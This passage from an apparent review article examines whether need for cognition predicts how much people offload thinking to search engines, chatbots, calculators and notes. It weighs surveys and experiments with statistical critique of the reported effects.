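These tests measure effort only indirectly, because they offer no easier option and a person can score well because the task comes easily. They do help answer one possible objection to the null results for demand selection. If people who score high on the scale found it much easier to switch rules, they would have less effort to avoid, and comparing them with low scorers would be unfair. The correlation of 0.01 suggests that switching is about equally hard for both groups.

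Brain recordings may show effort that test scores miss. Strobel and colleagues cite an n-back experiment in which people with high NFC showed a stronger response, as the task got harder, in a brain rhythm that researchers associate with mental effort.

### How far, and in which tasks

The scale predicts effort to some extent when people knowingly choose between easier and harder work, as in effort discounting, but the correlation is 0.17, about as small as the one between NFC and fluid intelligence. In demand selection, where people have to discover which work is easier, the relation is close to zero. Mækelæ and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.18 between NFC and scores on a set of reasoning problems, including items from the Cognitive Reflection Test. But such problems depend heavily on ability, and the people who did best on them rated them as less effortful.

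In the same studies, demand selection, effort discounting and the reasoning problems were all meant to measure a person's willingness to think hard, yet no two of them correlated at even 0.1. Someone who gives up money to avoid the 4-back is not especially likely to avoid switching rules. The *k* in the inequality may therefore depend on the kind of effort as well as on the person, in which case no single questionnaire score could predict it well for every task.

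The relation may also look weaker than it is because most participants were students, who tend to score above the middle of the scale, and a narrow range of scores makes correlations smaller. Strobel and colleagues offer another explanation, that psychologists design laboratory tasks to make nearly everyone behave the same way, which leaves little room for personality to matter. Everyday decisions about whether to use a tool might leave more room.

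Asking a chatbot is usually a conscious choice, like effort discounting, while accepting a wrong answer is more like demand selection. This evidence suggests that NFC is more likely to predict who asks than who catches a wrong answer, but neither relation is likely to be strong. A study needs about 270 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.17. If people also choose tools for reasons other than effort, such as speed or accuracy, the correlation may be nearer 0.10, and a study would need almost 800 people for the same chance of detecting it.

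## Surveys of phone and chatbot use

Surveys can reach the hundreds of people needed to detect a weak relation because researchers only have to ask participants how much they use a tool. Most recent surveys cover students and chatbots, but the work that first applied the miserliness account to technology was about smartphones.

### Smartphone search and reasoning problems

In 2015, psychologists Nathaniel Barr, Gordon Pennycook, Jennifer Stolz and Jonathan Fugelsang of the University of Waterloo published *The Brain in Your Pocket*. In three studies with 660 participants in total, they tested their hypothesis that people who avoid hard thinking let their phones' search engines do some of it for them.

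The studies measured thinking with performance tests, which covered verbal and number skills and included reasoning problems that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In one kind of problem, people judge whether a conclusion follows from two statements. "All birds have two legs" and "ostriches have two legs" do not prove that ostriches are birds, but the argument is easy to accept because the conclusion is true. In another kind, people might read that a group contains 995 farmers and 5 librarians and that one member is shy and loves books, then judge whether he is more likely to be a farmer or a librarian.

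Barr and colleagues asked participants to estimate how long they spent on their phones each day and how long they spent using search engines. People who did worse on the reasoning problems reported more time searching. According to the University of Waterloo's *Reliance on smartphones linked to lazy thinking*, time on social media and entertainment was generally unrelated to cognitive ability. This helps to rule out the possibility that poor reasoners simply gave high estimates for everything, since they would then have reported more time on social media too.

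Pennycook's explanation was that some people look up things they know or could easily learn because they are "unwilling to make the effort to actually think about it". But people can score low on a reasoning problem because they are unable to solve it as well as because they are unwilling to think, and Pennycook also described the result as a link between heavy smartphone use and lower intelligence. In *Slower is not always better*, Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017) looked for signs of unwillingness in the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose problems also have tempting wrong answers. If people fail because they don't bother to think, they should give wrong answers faster than right ones. Among 391 people, time spent was only weakly related to accuracy.

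The reasoning problems are also a poor substitute for the NFC scale, which correlates at only about 0.26 with the Cognitive Reflection Test. If NFC were related to search time only through what such problems measure, its correlation with search time would be the product of the two correlations. Even a correlation of −0.30 between reasoning scores and search time would then imply only about −0.08 between NFC and search time. A survey of NFC could therefore find almost no relationship even if Barr and colleagues' result is sound.

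Another possible explanation, which doesn't depend on laziness, is that people who know more need to search less. In the inequality from the first section, *u*, the mental effort a task takes unaided, is close to zero for someone who already knows the answer, and that person also gains little from looking it up. Knowledgeable people would therefore search less even if they disliked effort as much as everyone else. They may also search more efficiently. Because Barr and colleagues asked about time, someone who looks things up just as often but finishes sooner would count as a lighter user.

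On this reading, it isn't clear whether NFC should increase or decrease searching. High scorers know somewhat more than low scorers, so they should need to search less, but they are also more curious, so they should have more questions to look up.

Barr and colleagues left open whether phones change how people think. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo considered the possible explanations in a public radio column, WPSU's *Easy Knowledge Can Be A Dangerous Thing (Maybe)* (2015). Searching might make people think less, or people who already think less might search more. Both habits might also have a common cause. Lombrozo suggested that some people are bad at judging which approach suits a question, so they trust a hunch when a problem needs working out and reach for the phone when they could have answered from memory. Barr and colleagues had tested only one common cause, proneness to boredom,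 and it did not explain their result.

### What students hand over to AI

Several recent surveys measure NFC directly. Chang (2026), in *Development and validation of the AI cognitive offloading scale for Chinese college*, wrote 26 statements about using AI for study, gave them to 665 students and kept 20. The answers fell into three groups, which Chang named memory, assistive and thinking offloading. Another 1,123 students then rated the 20 statements and four that measured NFC.

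| Type of offloading | What the statements describe | Correlation with NFC |
|---|---|---|
| Memory (5 statements) | Letting AI store and find study material instead of memorizing it | −0.046 |
| Assistive (10 statements) | Having AI give complete answers, work through difficult logic, write drafts and summarize readings | −0.121 |
| Thinking (5 statements) | Trusting AI's analysis over one's own judgment, letting it choose between options, following its study plans | 0.006 |
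| All 20 | | −0.076 |

The correlations for assistive offloading and for the whole scale are statistically significant but tiny. NFC accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in assistive offloading and 0.6% of the variation in the whole scale. The correlation with thinking offloading is not significant. The sample is large enough to give a narrow 95% confidence interval, from about −0.05 to 0.06, so any relation between NFC and these answers is probably very weak.

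Judging by the groups' names, this is the opposite of what one would expect from the miserliness account. People who dislike thinking should be keenest to hand over thinking, but NFC was unrelated to that (0.006) and related to handing over assistance (−0.121). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since it is about three times its standard error, even before allowing for the overlap between the two groups of statements.

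The wording of the statements makes the pattern less strange. Most of the statements about actual thinking are in the assistive group, including one about having AI solve a hard problem instead of breaking it into steps. The statements in the thinking group are largely about deference, such as adopting AI's suggestions when unsure what to do. The assistive group is therefore closer to uptake and the thinking group closer to acceptance. Read this way, the survey barely fits the account's prediction about who asks and goes against its prediction about who believes the answer.

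The missing relation between NFC and memory is harder to explain, because one of the memory statements, that there is no need to spend effort memorizing what AI can retrieve at any time, plainly describes saving effort. One possible reason is that the NFC scale asks about complex problems and finding new solutions, and learning facts by heart is a different kind of effort. This fits the results of the laboratory tasks, in which people who avoided one kind of mental work did not especially avoid another.

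Some features of the questionnaire should have made a negative correlation easier to find. Several assistive statements contrast AI with doing the work oneself, for example getting results quickly instead of mastering the process. A student who has just agreed that thinking is no fun is already more likely to agree with these. Other assistive statements are opinions, including one that relying on AI for part of a complex task is smart and not lazy, which students can agree with without handing any work to AI.

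### From low need for cognition to problematic use

Kong, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *From cognitive need to problematic use*, surveyed students at one Chinese university about their chatbot use twice, four weeks apart, and analyzed the answers of 452 who took part both times. The first survey contained the 18-item NFC scale and five statements about good feelings from using AI, such as relief at solving a difficult assignment. The second measured whether students used AI mainly to avoid difficult tasks and whether their use had become problematic, for instance because they found it hard to stop.

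NFC correlated at −0.28 with problematic use, a much stronger relation than any in Chang's survey. Kong and colleagues proposed that it works through a chain. Students who like thinking less feel better when AI does the work, the good feeling teaches them to use AI to avoid difficulty, and avoidance turns into use they can't control. Their model put the strength of these links at −0.41, 0.45 and 0.30. The strength of the whole chain is the product:

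−0.41 × 0.45 × 0.30 ≈ −0.055

A student one standard deviation lower in NFC would score about 0.055 of a standard deviation higher on problematic use through this chain, roughly a fifth of the overall relation. The chain was stronger among students under high academic stress (−0.083) than among those under low stress (−0.028). It was also stronger among students with low AI literacy (−0.078) than among those with high AI literacy (−0.033, not significant). AI literacy here means skill at judging AI's output critically and using it ethically.

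A causal chain like this can fit the data well even if its arrows point the wrong way. Suppose that measure *X* affects measure *M* with strength *a*, *M* affects measure *Y* with strength *b*, and nothing else connects them. *X* and *Y* will then correlate at *a* × *b*. The correlation is the same if *Y* affects *M* and *M* affects *X*, or if *M* causes both, so statistics on how well a model fits cannot show which version is right. In this survey, NFC correlated with good feelings at −0.38, and good feelings correlated with avoidance at 0.42. All three versions imply a correlation of −0.16 between NFC and avoidance. The observed correlation was −0.25, so something besides good feelings probably connects the two.

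Only a gap in time between measurements could help establish direction, and in this chain the four weeks fall only between good feelings and avoidance. Students answered the questions about NFC and good feelings together, and later those about avoidance and problematic use together. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the shared timing of the later questions prevents firm conclusions about direction. Even the link across the four weeks is uncertain, because they did not measure avoidance in the first survey. Students who enjoyed AI's help may already have been using it to avoid difficulty.

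Two features of the sample also limit the result. Every student used AI for study at least once a week, so the survey can't show whether low scorers are more likely to use AI at all. The students also rated themselves very high on NFC, with an average of 4.25 out of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.88. One standard deviation above the average would be 5.13, which is off the scale, so many students must have scored at or near the top, where the scale can't distinguish between them.

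### The same relation with the opposite sign

Liu and Hou (2026), in *Problematic reliance on generative AI among university students*, surveyed 242 students once and found a correlation of 0.30 between need for cognition and problematic reliance. Kong and colleagues found a correlation of almost the same size, but negative. Liu and Hou used a similar measure of reliance, which covered overuse, difficulty cutting down, trouble finishing tasks independently and unease when AI was unavailable.

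The most likely reason for the difference is how they measured NFC. Instead of the standard scale, they used three statements adapted to learning with AI, and they say their labels refer to beliefs and experiences related to AI, not general traits. A student who enjoys working through hard ideas with a chatbot would score high on these statements and also use chatbots a lot. Someone who prefers to think alone might score low on them and high on the standard scale.

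Their reasoning also challenges the miserliness account in a way that does not depend on those three statements. They expected students high in NFC to find AI more useful because they could use it to test their views and compare explanations. The data were consistent with this, with a coefficient of 0.24 from NFC to perceived usefulness and 0.29 from perceived usefulness to problematic reliance. A chatbot can give people more to think about as well as save them thinking. In the inequality, having more to think about is a benefit that lowers *c*, the tool's other costs minus its other benefits, for the same people whose *k* is low. The two effects could cancel out, so NFC could influence reliance in both directions even if the correlation between them is near zero.

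Answering habits could also explain the positive sign. Liu and Hou measured eight things in one questionnaire, and all 28 correlations between them were positive, ranging from 0.29 to 0.48. Academic stress and pleasant feelings about AI correlated at 0.36. Some of these relations are probably real, but people also differ in how readily they agree with statements of any kind. If that readiness accounted for 30% of the variation in each of two unrelated scales, the scales would correlate at 0.30. Liu and Hou removed 15 people who gave the same answer to all 27 statements, but people with a milder form of the habit would have stayed in. Their statistical check showed no severe problem, though they say it can't rule one out.

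The 18-item scale that Kong and colleagues used gives some protection against the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content, because half its statements are reversed. In Chang's survey, agreeing with any of the 20 statements raises the offloading score. If agreeing with each of the four NFC statements also raised the NFC score, the habit would have made a negative relation look weaker. The wish to look thoughtful would make the relation look more negative.

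### Whether use changes the person

On the miserliness account, how much people like thinking affects how much they use tools. Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) propose the reverse in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*. They surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities and built a model in which trust in AI leads to routine use, which weakens habits of thought. Heavier users reported less reflection (−0.66), less critical thinking (−0.41) and less "need for understanding" (−0.21).

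Need for understanding is the drive to know why something works, not just how to do it. Choudhuri and colleagues measured it with statements from a different questionnaire, but it is close in meaning to NFC. The figure of −0.21 needs some caution because the paper gives its confidence interval as 0.09 to 0.34, which has the opposite sign. The box plots and the other figures all point to a negative relation, so the interval is probably missing its minus signs.

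Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that students may fall into a "cognitive debt cycle", in which they hand work to AI, get worse at doing it themselves and so need AI more. This could well happen, but a correlation has no direction, so a model in which need for understanding affects AI use would fit the figure of −0.21 just as well. They also describe need for understanding as a stable difference between people, which fits better with it coming first. They acknowledge that a survey at a single time shows associations and not causes, although they often write of "effects".

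Another possibility is that nobody's habits or traits have changed. The questions were about coursework, so a student who drafts essays with a chatbot may truthfully report reflecting less on her essays and still enjoy hard problems as much as ever. This might explain why AI use was much more closely related to reflection than to need for understanding.

To separate the two directions of influence, researchers would have to ask the same students the same questions at least twice. They could then test whether AI use in one year predicts a fall in NFC by the next, and whether low NFC in one year predicts a rise in AI use. Scherrer and colleagues did this for NFC and intelligence and found influence in both directions. Kong and colleagues could have run the same test on their chain if they had measured every variable in it twice.

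Whether the relation between use and thinking is positive or negative also depends on what kind of thinking the questions cover. In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, people who reported more critical thinking when using AI, such as checking its answers, tended to use it more often. The paper attributes this to regular users getting more practice at checking and learning where AI goes wrong. People who rarely use a chatbot have little opportunity to check its answers, so one would expect a positive relation even if heavy use did some harm to thinking elsewhere.

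### What people can report about their own use

All of these surveys rely on people knowing how much they use a tool and what they use it for, which is hard to remember when they make dozens of short searches or prompts a day. Memory errors unrelated to NFC would only weaken the correlations, but errors that vary with NFC could bias them. For example, people who value knowledge may remember their searches well and overestimate how many they make, while people who take no interest in what they look up may forget most of their searches. That would hide a negative relation between NFC and searching.

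*PAUSE* (2026), which describes a tool for people who want to examine their own AI use, raises a harder problem. People whose critical thinking habits have decayed may also have lost some of their ability to notice the decay. If so, the people who offload most would report their offloading least accurately, and better-worded questions would not fix that.

Wording is another problem. The tool's designer points out that some of its statements can't separate people who consult AI early from people who let it replace their own work. Chang's questionnaire has a similar weakness. One of its statements is about relying heavily on AI to simplify difficult material. Suppose two students agree with it. Priya reads the simple version to prepare for the original, then works through the original carefully. Jonas reads only the simple version. They get the same score, but Priya may be doing more thinking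 than she would have done without AI, since she might otherwise have given up on the text. If students high in NFC tend to use AI like Priya and students low in NFC like Jonas, their total scores could match even though their behavior differs as the miserliness account describes.

Kong and colleagues recommend adding records of what people do, such as how many prompts they send and how long their sessions last. These records would show how much people use AI, but they would not by themselves distinguish Priya from Jonas. An experiment can go further by giving everyone the same task and tool. Yu and colleagues counted who typed a prompt, so participants did not have to remember or describe their own use.

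## Experiments in which people may use an aid or not

### Small tasks and an optional chatbot

Yu and colleagues gave 498 US adults four short tasks each, with a chatbot below the answer box that they could use or ignore. Some people got an easier version of a task and others a harder one, such as naming one Olympic medalist or five, or adding 27 and 56 or adding seven numbers. Other tasks were to summarize a short passage, find a spelling mistake or write a thank-you message to a party guest. All the tasks take under five minutes without help. Sending the chatbot a single prompt counted as using AI.

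Participants used AI on 47% of the tasks. A separate sample read the same tasks and said whether they would rather do each one alone or with an AI model, and they picked AI for only 33%. The gap was largest on the easier versions, where 20% picked AI and 38% used it. Almost nobody wanted AI's help to find another word for "enjoy", yet 54% of the people who had to find one used it. These gaps may overstate how badly people misjudge themselves, because some participants already had an answer and asked the chatbot to confirm it. That counted as using AI, although they could fairly have said that they would do the task alone.

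After the tasks, participants filled in the six-item NFC scale. Yu and colleagues had expected high scorers to use AI less, as the miserliness account predicts, but they found no significant relation (β = −0.07, *p* = 0.50). The estimated effect is small. Someone who would otherwise use AI on 47% of tasks would use it on about 45% if they scored one unit higher in NFC. The estimate is uncertain, so there could be a weak relation in either direction.

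People's attitude to AI did predict use (β = 0.26, *p* < 0.001). If the same person's attitude were one unit more favorable, their predicted rate would rise from 47% to about 53%. But participants rated their attitude after the tasks too, and one of the four statements was about expecting to use AI in the future. Some may have rated AI more favorably because they had just found the chatbot useful, so part of the relation may reflect an effect of use on attitude.

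The order of the questions is less of a problem for the NFC result. People who have just had a chatbot add two numbers may be reluctant to say they enjoy thinking, but that would create a negative relation rather than hide one. The short form can't explain much either, since it is only slightly less reliable than the 18-item version.

NFC and attitude to AI were almost unrelated, correlating at 0.07 in this sample and between 0.05 and 0.19 in the three others that Yu and colleagues collected. If people who dislike thinking were especially keen on AI because it spares them effort, these correlations should be negative.

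### Whether there was effort to save

In the inequality from the first section, a person's dislike of effort matters only if the tool saves effort. The null result would therefore mean little if the chatbot saved no effort, and at first sight it saved none. Participants took about as long on tasks they did with AI as on tasks they did alone, and they rated the AI tasks as slightly more effortful (2.11 against 1.99 on a 7-point scale).

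This comparison is misleading because participants chose when to use AI. Suppose Omar finds a sum hard and would rate the effort it takes at 4 if he worked alone and 3 if he used a chatbot. Ruth finds the same sum easy and rates it at 1. If Omar uses the chatbot and Ruth doesn't, the average rating is 3 with AI and 1 without it, even though AI reduced Omar's effort.

Yu and colleagues avoided this problem in a second study, in which they randomly assigned 1,001 people to do the tasks with the chatbot or alone. The chatbot lowered the effort rating from 2.36 to 1.74. It saved 7.5 seconds on average, which was not significant, and added 10 seconds on the easier versions of the tasks. People spent 48.7 seconds writing the prompt and 37.6 seconds dealing with the reply.

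So AI saved some effort, but less than people expected. A sample of 600 people, 307 of whom were also among the 1,001, predicted how much effort the tasks would take with and without help. Those asked about AI expected it to lower the effort rating by 0.90 points, but the actual reduction was 0.62. People can rely only on their expectations when they choose whether to use a tool, so the miserliness account implies that low scorers should have used the chatbot more than high scorers.

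The effort of asking may have weakened the pull toward the chatbot. In a companion study with nearly the same tasks, Yu and colleagues found that people who pasted the instructions straight into the chat rated their effort 0.14 points lower than people who wrote their own prompts. For someone who dislikes effort, writing a prompt about 27 + 56 may be more work than doing the sum. If so, people with a high *k* would use the chatbot less on the smallest tasks and more on larger ones, and the two effects could partly cancel out in the average. Yu and colleagues tested whether the effect of NFC differed between the easier and harder versions of the tasks and found nothing significant, but even the harder versions were small.

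Low scorers might also differ in how much work they hand over once they use a chatbot. In *The role of (voluntary) large language model use and individual needs*, Maisch, Bipp and Walczok (2026) tested a related idea with 505 German workers, who did two work tasks without a chatbot, with instructions to use one, or with the choice of whether to use one. Chatbot use made the tasks seem to require less processing of information. The researchers expected this effect in people low in NFC, who would offload more, and the opposite effect in people high in NFC, who would use the chatbot to take their thinking further. The results did not support this prediction. However, the study measured how demanding the tasks seemed, not how much work each person gave to the chatbot.

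### Low scorers expected more from help

In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, NFC did predict how much time people thought help would save. The 600 people who made predictions guessed how long each task would take them alone and with help, either from AI or from another participant whom the researchers described as highly intelligent. People with lower NFC expected help to save more time (β = −5.41, *p* < 0.05), about five seconds more for each unit decrease in NFC. On average, people expected AI to save 55.7 seconds.

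The paper's main text gives this relation the opposite sign, stating that NFC "positively predicts" the expected saving. But the same sentence concludes that people less willing to think expect to save more. That fits only the negative coefficient in the appendix, so the appendix is almost certainly right.

The coefficient pools help from AI with help from a person, so it doesn't show that low scorers have a special faith in chatbots. It could even come entirely from how people see themselves, because people who expect to be slow alone will expect any kind of help to save them more time. The companion study, in which 401 people made predictions, adds only a little support. Yu and colleagues reported the relation there for two of the six NFC statements, that thinking is not one's idea of fun and that one would rather do something that requires little thought. Two results out of a possible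 six that narrowly pass the significance threshold are weaker evidence than a single test of the whole score.

Expectations like these should affect how much people use AI. In a third study, Yu and colleagues asked 592 participants afterward about the last two tasks. Those who thought they were faster alone had used AI less (β = −0.50), and those who thought the tasks took more effort alone had used it more (β = 0.41). People may have adjusted these opinions to fit what they had just done. Still, the results suggest that people with low NFC expect more help from AI and therefore use it more.

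Low scorers did not use AI more because the first link in the chain is weak. Five seconds is only about a tenth of the average time people expected AI to save, so the resulting effect on AI use would be small even if the later links were strong. Yu and colleagues also report the relation for time and not for effort, although effort is what low scorers are supposed to mind.

The reasons participants gave suggest that other motives have the opposite effect. Some used the chatbot to save time or effort, and some avoided it for the same reason. Others were curious about what it would answer, or thought using it was more fun. One wrote, "I used AI because it was there." People high in NFC are probably more curious than others, so curiosity could lead them to use the chatbot about as often as a dislike of effort leads low scorers to use it. A few people, however, said they preferred to use their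 own brains, which is the motive the account attributes to high scorers.

Whether people had just used AI had a much larger effect. Before the last two tasks, the researchers required some participants to do two tasks with AI and others to do two alone. Those who had used AI chose it for 44.5% of the remaining tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. Yu and colleagues note that this difference may be simple inertia and may not last.

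### Economics problems and phone contracts

Need for cognition might matter more when a task requires hard thinking. In *Do students need to think hard?*, Moșoi, Maican and colleagues (2025) gave Romanian students four financial problems, such as how much interest €2,500 earns in three years at 10% a year, compounded annually (€827.50). Students could use any tool they liked, including ChatGPT, a search engine, a spreadsheet or pen and paper, and after each problem they ticked the tools they had used. Nobody fully solved the last problem, so the researchers scored AI use on the other three. The average score was 0.91 out of 3, and about half of the 487 students had used AI at least once.

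According to the paper's abstract, students with high NFC and high scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) relied less on AI, but the paper's tables do not show this. NFC and AI use correlated at 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.07 to 0.11, and the corresponding path in the researchers' model was 0.014 (*p* = 0.754). Students with higher CRT scores tended to use AI slightly more, with a correlation of 0.10.

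The abstract's claim may come from a different result. AI use weakened the relation between CRT scores and success on the problems (−0.145), which suggests that reflective students gained less from AI than others did. This result doesn't show which students chose to use AI.

This test has some advantages over the one by Yu and colleagues. Students filled in the full 18-item scale before they saw the problems, so neither a short form nor the order of the questions can explain the null result. However, the researchers counted only the use of ChatGPT and similar tools. A student who found a formula with a search engine or used a spreadsheet to do the work scored zero, even if she did so to avoid thinking. Only 504 of the 791 enrolled students finished. If students who dislike mental work were more likely to drop out, the remaining sample would contain too few of them.

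The relation also seems to differ by field of study. The path from NFC to AI use was 0.239 higher among the 129 psychology students than among the 358 economics students (*p* = 0.023). If the overall path of 0.014 is roughly the size-weighted average of the two groups, the path was about −0.05 for economics and 0.19 for psychology. Students from outside economics who like a challenge may have used ChatGPT to get into an unfamiliar problem, while those who do not may have guessed. But the researchers compared the two groups on many paths, so this difference may be due to chance.

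*Enhancing decision quality through computer-based decision aids* (2025) describes an experiment in which 206 German-speaking adults chose a cell phone contract for a person with given needs (360 minutes of calls, 45 texts and 3,100 MB of data a month). A simulated website gave them information on 48 contracts from 11 providers. One group had only the website. A second group could also click a button to open a cost calculator, which listed the contracts from best to worst once the user had entered the person's needs. A third group had the calculator and saw a message that recommended it as easy, accurate and endorsed by consumer protection authorities.

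The researchers logged clicks and estimated with a model that 73% of people used the calculator without the message and 95% with it. NFC did not significantly predict use (*b* = 0.57, *p* = 0.197), and the estimate was positive, so high scorers were if anything more likely to use the calculator. But only 136 people had the calculator, and the two rates imply that only about 21 of them did not use it, which is too few to rule out even a fairly strong relation.

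NFC mattered more for the quality of people's choices. The researchers scored each choice from 0 to 1, where 1 was the cheapest contract for the given needs. The table shows the average score, with the number of people in brackets. "Low" and "high" mean more than one standard deviation below or above the average NFC score.

| NFC | Website only | Calculator available | Calculator recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
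| Low | 0.48 (9) | 0.81 (6) | 0.81 (13) |
| Average | 0.78 (49) | 0.85 (48) | 0.89 (47) |
| High | 0.85 (12) | 0.94 (8) | 0.92 (14) |

People low in NFC chose much worse than the rest without the calculator, but almost as well when they had it. Some of these groups were very small, but the researchers also ran a regression on everyone's full NFC score, as critics of splitting participants into groups recommend. NFC was clearly related to the quality of the choice in the website-only group. This relation disappeared in the group with the recommended calculator, and the difference was significant (*p* = 0.022). The calculator without the message did not change the relation significantly (*p* = 0.31). People high in NFC also had little room to improve because they were already close to the maximum.

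These results make it more puzzling that need for cognition was unrelated to uptake. In the inequality, a better answer is one of the benefits that lower *c*. Low scorers had the most to gain from the calculator and presumably minded the effort of comparing 48 contracts the most, so both sides of the inequality should have favored using it. They may not have known how much it would help them. They are also probably hastier readers, who may overlook a button in the corner of a website.

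### Confidence in oneself and in the aid

People may ask for help because they doubt they can manage without it. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, tested this with 200 US adults, who each wrote plans for four events, such as a staff retreat and a camping trip. Before each plan, participants rated their confidence in planning the event themselves, in the AI's information about it and in their ability to work with the AI. They could then click for the AI's advice. The prompt was already written, and everyone who clicked got the same answer for a given event. The writer of the most complete plan for each event would win $10.

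Participants asked for advice on 81% of the events. An increase of one standard deviation in confidence in the AI multiplied the odds of asking by about five (*B* = 1.64), while the same increase in self-confidence divided them by about five (*B* = −1.68). Both relations are far stronger than any that researchers have found between NFC and use. Participants gave the ratings before choosing whether to ask, so asking could not have changed the ratings for that event. It could have changed later ratings, since people who took advice became more confident in the AI afterward.

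Confidence also predicted acceptance, but much less strongly. Colombatto and colleagues measured acceptance as the similarity between a person's plan and the AI's text, on a scale from 0 to 1. Similarity fell by 0.03 for each standard deviation increase in self-confidence and rose by 0.02 for each standard deviation increase in confidence in the AI. Most people who asked for advice copied much of it, whatever their confidence, and 53% of their plans were more than 80% similar to it.

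The researchers had also removed an important step from each of the AI's plans. People who had asked for advice included the missing step in 15% of their plans, and people who had not asked included it in 30%. Neither kind of confidence predicted who would include the step. Few people did, so a relation would have been hard to detect, but the result fits the idea that asking for advice and noticing its faults depend on different things.

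Low confidence is often justified. *Cognitive Offloading in the Age of AI* (Thum and Papenmeier, 2025) reports an experiment in which 198 people solved arithmetic problems alone in one block, with a simulated AI in another, and with a choice between the two in a third. People with better math skills offloaded less, and people offloaded more when the AI typed its answers faster. Some of what looks like laziness may therefore be a lack of skill. A person who is bad at arithmetic has good reason to ask for help, and may still enjoy thinking about other things. Need for cognition correlates only at about 0.2 with intelligence, so it would reflect little of this difference in skill.

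In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of beliefs and incentives in an experiment. Participants practiced fractions with an AI assistant that offered guidance and gave full answers only on request. Between problems, some participants saw feedback on how much help they had asked for so far and what that meant for their skills. This feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for a full answer (odds ratio 0.47), and the participants who saw it also did better on a later test without AI.

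Other participants could earn points for doing more of the work. A correct answer was worth 10 points with no AI or only general guidance, 5 with an intermediate result from the assistant and 1 with the full answer. Maier and colleagues found no evidence that this changed how often people asked for full answers. If people mostly asked to save effort, a tenfold difference in reward should have made some of them reconsider, though the points may have meant little to them. But the feedback worked without offering any reward, which suggests that many people had not thought about what they were giving up.

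### Why use varied so much between experiments

The experiments that measured NFC agree that it did not predict who used the aid. They disagree widely on how many people used it, and on what did predict use:

| | Small tasks | Economics problems | Phone contracts | Event plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What asking took | Writing a prompt | Opening a chatbot and writing a prompt | Entering a few numbers | A couple of clicks |
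| Share who used the aid | 47% of tasks | About 30% of problems | 73% of people, or 95% after a recommendation | 81% of events |
| How researchers recorded use | Prompts sent | Students' own reports | Clicks | Clicks |
| NFC as a predictor | None found | None found | None found | Not measured |
| What did predict use | Attitude to AI, recent use of AI | CRT scores, weakly | Seeing a recommendation | Confidence in oneself and in the AI |

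How much people used the aid depended partly on the effort of asking. They used it most when they only had to make a few clicks or enter a few numbers, and less when they had to put a request into words. The benefit of using the aid also mattered. Comparing 48 contracts by hand is slow and error-prone, and a complete event plan could win money, but an aid helps very little with a sum like 27 + 56. The economics students had a hard task and a good reason to get help, but they took part in May and June 2023, when ChatGPT was about six months old and many of them had little experience with it. They could also use several other tools.

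When nearly everyone uses an aid, it is hard for any trait to show an effect. If 95% of people use a calculator, people with low NFC can't use it much more than everyone else does. A relation with NFC is easiest to find when about half the people use the aid, as in the study by Yu and colleagues, which was also the largest in the table.

Confidence may predict use better than NFC partly because the questions about confidence were more specific. Colombatto and colleagues asked people about the event they were about to plan and the tool they were about to see. In the study by Yu and colleagues, 17.5% of participants used AI on all four tasks and 20.7% on none, so about 62% used it on some tasks but not others. A single NFC score can't explain why the same person uses AI for one task and not the next, but confidence can change between tasks, so it can help explain this.

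This gives confidence an advantage that has nothing to do with whether people are lazy. For a fairer comparison, researchers would ask people before each task how much effort they expected it to take and how much they minded that effort, then compare the answers with their confidence. This could also show how much the two overlap, since people who doubt they can solve a problem probably also expect it to be hard work. None of the experiments in the table measured both NFC and confidence before people chose, so they cannot show whether the low NFC scorers who asked for help disliked the effort or doubted they could do the task.

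## Memory tasks and what predicts offloading in them

Psychologists have studied offloading most closely with memory tasks, in which people can either keep something in mind or leave it on a screen or on paper. Researchers can also test how well each person does without the aid, so they can separate needing an aid from liking to use one. Almost nobody has measured NFC in these tasks, but the tasks do provide evidence about people's motives for offloading, which the miserliness account makes claims about.

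### Reminders, second looks and notes

Sam Gilbert introduced the intention offloading task in *Strategic offloading of delayed intentions into the external environment* (2015). Participants drag numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order, except for a few that have to go elsewhere. Circle 3, for example, might have to go to the top. Participants can remember this, or drag circle 3 next to the top edge at the start so that its position reminds them when its turn comes. Participants set more reminders when they had more to remember and when they were likely to be distracted.

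A later version, from Gilbert, Bird and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Use of Reminders*, puts a price on reminders. A special circle earns 10 points if the participant relies on memory and fewer with reminders, and the lower amount changes from round to round. In some rounds the researchers impose one method or the other, which shows how accurate each person is with both. Someone who cared only about points would be indifferent between the two methods when reminders paid

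10 × (accuracy from memory ÷ accuracy with reminders)

Suppose Hugo gets 60% of the special circles right from memory and 100% with reminders. He should be indifferent between memory and reminders when reminders earn him 6 points per circle. If he is indifferent at 4 points instead, his reminder bias is 6 − 4 = 2. He would then use reminders that earn him 5 points per circle, although his memory would earn him 6 on average.

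In the pattern copy task, people rebuild a pattern of 12 colored squares on an empty grid. They can see only the pattern or their copy at any moment, but can switch as often as they like. More looks at the pattern count as more offloading, because someone who looks 12 times has to remember only one square at a time, while someone who looks twice has to remember about six.

The third task is ordinary short-term recall with optional notes. Participants hear between 2 and 10 letters, about one a second, and then report them in order. In one part they have only their memory, and in the other they may write the letters down. Chiappe, Vu and Tornquist (2025), in *The role of short-term memory, type of practice and metacognitive judgments*, gave this task to 158 students:

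| Letters in the list | Lists written down | Accuracy from memory alone | Accuracy when notes were allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 97% | 99% |
| 4 | 37% | 92% | 91% |
| 6 | 78% | 35% | 85% |
| 8 | 94% | 7% | 80% |
| 10 | 97% | 1% | 68% |

Students mostly took notes when they needed them. But they also wrote down more than a third of the four-letter lists, even though notes did not make them more accurate on those lists. They may have wanted to avoid the effort of remembering four letters, or wrongly believed that notes would help. Habit also played a part. Of the students who had practiced on long lists, 24% later wrote down every list, compared with 6% of those who had practiced on short ones. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much effort they expected writing to take.

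### Working memory

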